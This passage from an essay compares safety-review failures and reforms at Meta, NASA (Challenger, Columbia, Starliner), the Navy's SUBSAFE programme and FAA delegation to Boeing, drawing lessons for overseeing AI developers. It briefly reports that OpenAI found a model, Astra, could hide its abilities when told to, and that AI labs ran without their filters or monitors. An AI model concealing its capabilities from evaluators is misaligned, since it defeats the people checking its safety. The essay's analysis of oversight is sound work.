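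In the few paragraphs of the judgment about chatbots, Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet professed "exasperated surprise" that they didn't use chatbots as instructed. He thought misuse was entirely to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor. He made no finding about Zuckerberg's role, so the dispute over what the 2024 messages prove remains unresolved.

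Meta said it would appeal and keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts", according to KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

Torrez also asked for an outside child safety monitor, but the judge refused because the state had described the monitor's standards so vaguely that the monitor would have had to set them as well as check whether Meta met them. Meta must instead report on its own compliance twice a year for five years, and the state can go back to court if Meta doesn't comply. The judge may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if disputes about it become frequent.

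Three weeks later, on August 26, Meta agreed to settle a separate child safety and privacy case with other states by paying up to $17 billion over ten years and accepting an outside auditor. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can talk to the attorneys general. If the auditor's remit covers the subject, an employee with a worrying document could take it to the auditor instead of a journalist. The published summaries list changes such as time limits and fewer notifications, but they don't mention chatbots or say whether Meta can dismiss the auditor. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* notes that the judge still had to approve the deal when the parties announced it.

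### Replacing the reviewers with software

People had approved the chatbot standards, so human review does not guarantee that harmful rules are rejected. But by the spring of 2025 Meta was removing people from most of its other risk reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its assessments of whether product changes might invade privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content.

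Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve a change before a team could send it to billions of users. Under the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

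Meta responded that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex questions, and that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. The documents cast doubt on the first claim because they show Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme, but the size of that investment has little bearing on who should make the decisions.

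There is a good case for automating some reviews. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior approves things without studying them, and a reviewer who no longer has to read thousands of trivial changes has more time for the dangerous ones. Whether the dangerous changes reach a reviewer depends less on the 90% automation figure than on who decides which changes need human review. Suppose human reviewers miss 20% of harmful changes and the software misses 40%. Then 22% of harmful changes get through if nine in ten of them reach a person, and 38% get through if only one in ten does. Either result is possible with 90% of all reviews automated, because most changes are harmless.

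Meta lets product teams decide which projects to send to human reviewers, but according to NPR it judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them a reason to send too few. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta's audits could catch some of these mistakes, but NPR doesn't say whether the audits happen before launch. Letting the remaining human reviewers examine any project they choose would be safer than relying on teams to request a review.

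## NASA's shuttle launches and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

NASA and the US Navy both decide whether their own craft are safe to use, much as AI developers do with their models. Neither organisation needed an outsider's approval for a launch or a dive. NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each. Both times, engineers had raised concerns about the problem that destroyed the shuttle. The Navy used to lose a submarine outside combat about every three years, but it has never lost one that it had certified under SUBSAFE, the safety programme it started in 1963.

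### Challenger: a five-minute break that lasted thirty

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past both rings, it could destroy the shuttle. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, the second could seal the joint, but after that its ability to do so was doubtful.

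On paper, NASA had a strict hierarchy for catching such problems. Thiokol certified the boosters in writing to managers at NASA's Marshall centre, who certified them to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme and reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. But Aldrich and Moore knew only what the lower levels told them. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

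On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. They arranged a conference call with NASA for that evening. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and it had left the worst soot between the rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

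NASA's managers had some grounds for objecting. A launch at 75°F had also left soot, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had left far more, but he had no data to quantify the danger. Mulloy said that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said such a rule might prevent NASA from launching until April. He also had results from two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection.

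Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot again and a colleague sketched the joint, but both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

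Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning.

Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to clear the launch. Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol in effect had a veto. If Kilminster had said no again, NASA would very probably have postponed the launch. But the people who wanted to launch were also Thiokol's customer, so the veto led them to put pressure on Thiokol. (Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator face similar pressure from their employer.) The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but Lund's testimony fits the commission's account better than it fits theirs.

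### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, his engineers instead found themselves trying to show that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He didn't notice the change until several days later.

No engineer could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held during the accident itself, so anyone who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good reason to think the risk was higher than usual, but they could not say how much higher.

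Suppose an engineer thinks a joint has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Given that opinion and the same evidence, NASA would wait if it had to be 99% sure of the joints before launching, but would go ahead if someone had to show that a joint would fail before it would delay. At one in ten, waiting for a warmer day is worthwhile unless the delay does more than a tenth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew, which a few days' delay plainly would not have done.

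Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, tried to restore the usual burden of proof during the break. He said he understood why NASA disputed the proposed 53°F minimum, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature to which the motor was supposedly qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would stay warm for hours even at 100 below zero. He kept arguing after the conference ended, and NASA's managers told him it wasn't his concern.

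Several people could still have stopped the launch, but nobody told them what had happened. Mulloy and his boss called Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. about the weather where ships were to recover the spent boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that NASA wouldn't have launched if he and his colleagues had known about the 53°F recommendation. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his claim is plausible because he also said that NASA mostly went by its written launch criteria, and a temperature limit would have been one of them.

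### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* reports that NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike in the launch footage the next morning. They wanted better pictures, so the head of their group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about having the Defense Department photograph the wing in orbit. Hale knew the procedure and had the security clearance, and he pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a NASA case study (2013). A team of engineers assessing the damage also asked for images.

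Shuttle managers refused the request for pictures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they had decided long before any analysis began that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem, and they spent at least as much time on whether people had followed the proper channels as on why anyone wanted a picture. The journalist Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, and nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew.

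The engineers now had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged, without the photographs that could have shown it. The board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, and that a manager should have asked for proof that Columbia was unharmed. The managers only had to turn down a request for information. That feels like a much smaller decision than overruling a finding of danger, and it leaves less of a record.

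Without images, the engineers relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission managers then heard a three-minute version. Engineers at two NASA centres described their worries in emails that never reached those managers. NASA's safety staff were present at every stage but, according to the board, "largely silent".

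### Why the safety staff said so little

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Safety staff at the NASA centres still depended on the programmes for money, because each programme bought safety services from a centre and decided how much to buy. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one person on his safety staff.

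One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles that spanned the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, so he was supposed to assess his own work independently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called his position a single point of failure. A safety officer in that system could either approve the engineers' analysis without checking it or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

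The programme could also waive its own safety rules. It tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA hadn't reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had gradually come to treat foam damage as normal, as it had with O-ring damage before. The design allowed for neither, but engineers took each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate more damage.

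Outsiders repeatedly warned NASA about its safety organisation. The government's General Accounting Office reported in 1990 that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation, and recommended central funding. A review team said much the same in 1999, and a task force in 2002 suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch. NASA never centralised the funding. These reviewers were right, but none of them could make NASA act on their advice. Another outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, was too reassuring. In 1996 it found that handing shuttle operations to a contractor hadn't created unacceptable risks, but within three years the next reviewers warned that cost-cutting had eroded NASA's ability to manage risk.

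### What the Navy does with a submarine

The Navy's programme also began after a disaster, the sinking of USS Thresher with 129 people aboard during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to seawater at full pressure. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, she had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy thinks that one or more joints failed and that spray then shorted the electrics and shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have lifted her to the surface.

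Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the programme's one purpose is to keep the sea out and make sure that a flooding submarine can get back to the surface. The Navy draws a boundary around every structure and component that matters for this, and certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of everything inside it.

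Certification depends on what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, such as weld records, pressure tests and signed statements by the people who did the work. If the record is missing, the Navy does not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Those who want the submarine to go to sea must therefore always prove that it is safe. Under such a rule, Thiokol would have had to produce evidence that the joint worked at 26°F, and it had none.

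Three groups at the Navy's ship engineering command share the work:

- Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and answer for cost and schedule.
- The technical authority, a group of engineers with formal warrants for their subjects, writes the requirements and decides on any exceptions.
- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including contractors and headquarters.

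When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two groups present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the certification until a problem is resolved, but none can clear a submarine alone. Sullivan didn't say who decides that a problem is resolved, so it isn't certain that each has a true one-way veto. The safety office and the technical authority's representative are independent of the programme manager, but they work in the directorate headed by the official who signs the certification for a submarine coming out of major maintenance.

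Auditors check each new or overhauled submarine by inspecting a sample of the work and its records. They also periodically check whether each shipyard and office follows the rules in general. To keep a submarine's certificate valid, anyone who opens up a certified system for repairs has to record, test and sign for the work before the system counts as certified again.

### How good the record is

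Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion didn't have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme wouldn't have prevented.

The fall from 13 expected losses to one is far too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it. Submarines in 1915 were primitive, and navigation, training and hull design would have improved anyway. Sullivan, who was in charge of the programme's technical requirements, also had a reason to speak well of it. Still, the Navy found hundreds of probable bad joints in one submarine in 1963, and certifying only documented joints directly addresses that problem.

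Sullivan acknowledged a bad period in the 1980s, when audits and a series of equipment failures showed that people had grown complacent and had begun to treat the standards as goals. The Navy commissioned a review by senior experts, and the loss of Challenger gave it more urgency. The Navy was reviewing itself, yet it noticed its decline before anyone died, which NASA twice failed to do. The difference seems to be that the Navy's auditors inspected welds and records themselves, whereas NASA's safety staff mostly read what the shuttle programme gave them.

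The safety office became an independent organisation within its directorate only in September 1985. For its first 22 years, SUBSAFE had strict requirements and audits but not the full separation that people now admire, and it lost no certified submarine in those years either. Separation may have rescued a programme that was deteriorating, but it can't explain the whole safety record.

### The Columbia board's recommendation

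The Columbia board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, with the Navy's nuclear reactor programme and with the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets before launch. NASA had already begun its own comparison with SUBSAFE in August 2002, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). The joint NASA and Navy team finished its first report on December 20, less than four weeks before Columbia took off, but what it had learned about the Navy wasn't enough to change how NASA handled the foam.

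The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reasoned that a manager who answers for cost and schedule will sooner or later trade safety against them, however conscientious he is. The shuttle programme controlled its schedule, its budget, its technical requirements and the waivers to those requirements. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, whom Warwick quoted in a report on the findings. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would:

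- set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch;
- get its money from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The first two powers would have mattered most. They would have stopped Mulloy from waiving the O-ring constraint six times and the shuttle programme from reclassifying falling foam as routine.

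The board had weaker evidence for this remedy than for its diagnosis of NASA. It chose three organisations because they had good records, and didn't look for any that had failed despite having an independent technical authority. It reported that rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial rockets, but the two groups may also have differed in design, budget and experience. The board also said that the "third key" was not a perfect solution. But the argument doesn't depend much on those figures, because NASA's history showed what happens without an independent technical authority.

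The reactor programme's director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder to remove someone for being inconvenient, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year.

### Starliner: a test of the new rules

NASA adopted much of the recommendation. Its rules for spaceflight programmes, as revised in 2021, give technical authority to separate chains of officials for engineering, safety and health, who are funded independently of the programmes. A programme needs their agreement before it accepts a serious safety risk. An employee who thinks a decision is badly wrong can file a formal dissent, which goes to more senior officials in both the programme and the technical chain and, if necessary, to NASA's administrator. The technical authorities can delay a programme manager's decision, but the administrator has the final say.

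In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts to the International Space Station in Starliner, a new capsule built by Boeing. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and NASA had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it. NASA sent Starliner back empty. The astronauts, who had expected to stay for eight to ten days, returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit.

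In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew, although nobody could prove that its thrusters would fail again. NASA had failed to make the same cautious choice in 1986, when it launched the shuttle Challenger. The 2024 decision embarrassed Boeing and left NASA with only one American spacecraft that could carry crews to the station. The empty capsule landed safely, but that doesn't make the decision a mistake, because NASA couldn't have known it would.

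The way NASA reached that decision was much less impressive. In February 2026 it published a 311-page investigation of the Starliner flight. WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said disagreements about how to bring the crew home had "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct". Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one unnamed employee who told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Another said that managers filtered out or dismissed input that didn't fit the outcome they wanted.

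The anonymous complaints should be read with some caution because they came from people who had lost arguments. Isaacman said that Starliner shouldn't have carried a crew on that flight at all, but he had flown to orbit twice with SpaceX and had little reason to protect Boeing or his predecessors. However, the investigation also found that NASA had accepted flying with technical problems it didn't fully understand, which is harder to attribute to resentment. Managers approved the launch even though NASA had rules on dissent, and a formal right to object is of little use to people who have concluded that objecting is pointless.

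After the flight, NASA at first let the programme that oversees Starliner investigate itself. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that Isaacman called this "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". He reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that he blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule. The programme overseeing Starliner seems to have influenced whether the flight counted as a mishap, much as the shuttle programme decided what counted as an anomaly twenty years earlier.

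As a result of the investigation, NASA won't put astronauts in Starliner again until 2028, after further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

### How much the Navy owes to a simple hazard

SUBSAFE deals with an old and well-understood danger. Engineers know how much pressure seawater exerts at a given depth and how to test whether a pipe will withstand it. The Navy builds submarines in classes, so what it learns from one applies to the next. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. An inspector who finds a bad weld can cite a written requirement instead of arguing with an admiral about probabilities. Boisjoly had no such requirement to cite and had to rely on photographs and a strong suspicion.

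The shuttle was much harder to certify in this way. It was an experimental vehicle, though NASA treated it as routine, and nearly every flight produced something unexpected. If NASA had grounded it for every departure from its design, it would hardly have flown. Grounding it that often might have been right, but no safety office could have imposed those groundings quietly.

The Navy's reactor programme shares SUBSAFE's discipline, and by 2003 it had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. A reactor is far more complicated than a pipe joint, so the discipline must help with more than simple hazards. But the Navy also had half a century of experience with one kind of machine, while the shuttle had spent about three years in orbit in total.

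Judging whether a new AI model has a dangerous ability is more like judging the shuttle than judging a submarine. Developers have no agreed list of requirements, and results from one model may not apply to the next. The evidence is also less reliable if a model can hide its abilities, as OpenAI found Astra could when told to. A technical authority would face the same uncertainty as everyone else, but it could at least insist that uncertainty counts against going ahead.

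Several of the failures at AI companies, however, were more like a leaking pipe. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off its contractor chats for eleven months. OpenAI ran hacking tests without its existing monitors, on computers with a route to the internet. A company can require in writing, before work starts, that the filter be on, the monitor running and the route closed. It can also demand a record for each and send someone from outside the research team to check. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7 after rebuilding the package server, the Navy's rule about repairs would have required someone to test the repaired barrier and sign a statement that it held before any agent ran again.

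## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that its design meets the safety rules. Most of the people who check a Boeing design against those rules work for Boeing. The FAA authorises them to sign on its behalf that a part or system complies, an arrangement called delegation. The law gives them the power to refuse, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But Boeing wants the signature and pays their salaries, a conflict of interest that NASA's independently funded technical authorities don't face.

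The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The fullest account of who knew what is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and are plainly angry with Boeing, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and quote the important emails.

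### How a company signs for its regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than half a century. It used to appoint engineers individually, some of them Boeing employees, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the current system, fully in place by 2009, the FAA authorises the company as a whole. Boeing selects and manages about 1,500 signatories, and its managers and advisers act as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists. This arrangement spares the FAA many routine questions, but an international review team found that it also kept signatories from raising concerns freely.

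There are good reasons to delegate. The FAA office that oversees Boeing had about 45 staff in 2019, including 24 engineers, or roughly one for every 60 signatories. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft far better than a civil servant could. Regulators in other countries delegate too. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period.

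That record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not how much delegation contributed. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also keep aircraft safe, and many of the aircraft in service had been certified before 2009. The record also excludes the MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. Still, nobody has a realistic plan for the FAA to do all this work itself, so which decisions it delegates matters more than whether it delegates.

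The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the FAA didn't hear about MCAS

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up, which can make an aircraft stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

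Several Boeing signatories had known about parts of this problem for years, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found:

| When | What signatories knew or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One agreed to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system | No evidence that the signatory told the FAA why |
| 2015 | One asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
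| 2015 to 2018 | Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of them told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a response within four seconds |
| 2016 | One asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing made minor changes and didn't tell the FAA about the concern |
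| 2017 | One knew that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them without telling the FAA |

In the 2013 case, Boeing's staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer later argued that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The team did agree to keep the name inside the company, but according to the same record, Boeing would tell outsiders that MCAS was an addition to the older system.

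Most of this silence broke no rule. Signatories could refuse to certify that a system complied, but they had no general duty to report concerns about one that did. When Boeing reviewed the 2016 concern about repeated activation, it found "No real requirement violation". A signatory who thought MCAS was dangerous but compliant had no grounds to refuse certification. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy has a similar gap.

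Boeing's description of MCAS also affected who would examine it. The FAA decides what to review itself partly based on what the manufacturer tells it, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety. The FAA at first kept the review of the safety documents that dealt with MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. Meta's product teams have the same kind of influence when they decide which changes a human should review.

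In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. That office agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it but didn't tell their colleagues. Boeing's chief engineer on the project approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. His approval was close to what Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping.

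### How many signatories felt pressure

Boeing surveyed its signatories in November 2016, while they were certifying the MAX, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as Boeing's experts and as the FAA's representatives.

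The committee sometimes writes that the 39% "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, which is roughly one in seven of the 1,500 signatories even if no one else felt any pressure.

When Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the survey, he stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help employees much if reporting pressure could damage their careers.

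The FAA had already tried to fix this through a settlement that took effect in January 2016, in which Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its delegation programme would not advocate for the company. The FAA later alleged that employees in two of the units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that managers outside the programme had put undue pressure on signatories between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. It proposed a fine of about $1.07 million.

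### When FAA managers overruled FAA engineers

A signatory who goes to the FAA needs the agency to support a refusal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several cases in which FAA managers didn't support their own engineers.

One disagreement concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder, which fragments from a bursting engine could cut. In 1989 engine fragments disabled the controls of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, and at least six FAA specialists refused to endorse it. An expert panel agreed with the specialists in January 2017, as did the board that had convened it. The responsible manager answered that the agency had followed its rules and procedures. The FAA certified the aircraft despite the objections of at least 18 of its officials, 13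 of them technical experts.

Another case concerned the 787, a larger Boeing airliner with carbon-fibre wings. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wings to carry away the current from a lightning strike, which could otherwise ignite the fuel inside. It then decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management overturned the rejection.

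Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with Boeing building the wings before they were approved. He said Boeing was risking its own money, since it couldn't deliver them without approval. But an FAA official involved in the case thought Boeing was gaming the system, because once the wings existed, a refusal would cost the company millions. Both can be right, because the more money a company risks, the stronger its argument for approval becomes. An AI developer that has already trained an expensive model can put its reviewers in the same position.

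The committee doesn't connect the cable or the foil to any accident, and it accepts that specialists can be too cautious and that managers may overrule them. Its stronger example is the 787's lithium batteries. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel in case of fire. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's signatories, who accepted batteries without an enclosure. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them in a fire, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

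These managers worked outside Boeing, but they still overruled reviewers to clear its aircraft. External review removes a company's control over the reviewer's career, but the company can still appeal to the reviewer's boss. One FAA employee said in an internal survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff answered the survey, but the rudder and lightning cases are consistent with the complaint.

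### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with signatories, for example by threatening or harassing them, and required the FAA to approve new signatories individually. It also ordered an outside review of delegation.

The review panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and visits to six Boeing sites, according to the FAA. The panel found that signatories still doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Some told the panel that managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). Koenig (2024) reported that the panel also found a "disconnect" over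 safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers.

Boeing had reorganised the management of its signatories, which left fewer openings for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide whom to furlough, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). This kind of retaliation is hard to prohibit. Someone witnesses a threat, but a signatory who gets a slightly smaller pay rise may never learn whether the reason was innocent. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

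In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a cover over an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reports that federal investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee outside the delegation programme pressured a signatory to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the signatory had already determined that the aircraft didn't comply. Boeing had 30 days to respond and said it was working to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

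This happened about three years after the new law took effect, so the ban on interference hadn't stopped it. The FAA did find out, which is mildly encouraging. The fine is the legal maximum, but it would hardly matter to a manager worried about a late delivery, because Boeing's gross profit in 2018 came to about $3.1 million every hour and a half.

Two weeks later the FAA returned some authority to Boeing. The agency had been issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX since 2019 and every new 787 since 2022. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible way to restore trust, because FAA inspectors can compare the aircraft they check with those that Boeing's signatories approve.

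### What the power to refuse is worth

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had no such power. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping procedures, and he recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept raising output, and Pierson retired early that August. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to the crashes. But Boeing could ignore his warning by continuing production, whereas it couldn't ignore the signatory in the FAA's 2025 case because the aircraft needed a signature. To get it, someone had to apply pressure that the law forbids and the FAA could punish.

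Legal authority therefore makes a refusal harder to ignore, but it doesn't make refusing safe for the signatory. Signatories can also refuse only designs that break a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they miss 20% of the dangerous designs that break a rule and give in to pressure on 10% of those they catch. Then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28% of the dangerous rule-breaking designs are approved. If a quarter of all dangerous designs break no rule, signatories must approve those too, so 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 46% of all dangerous designs are approved.

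Removing all the pressure would reduce that only to 40%. Letting signatories refuse any design they thought dangerous would reduce it to 28%, even under the same pressure, if they were as good at spotting dangers that no rule mentions. They probably wouldn't be quite that good, but some did ask the right questions about MCAS. Requiring signatories to send such questions straight to the FAA would have given its engineers a chance to act, without giving 1,500 people the power to ground an aircraft on a hunch.

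## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the second partner in an audit

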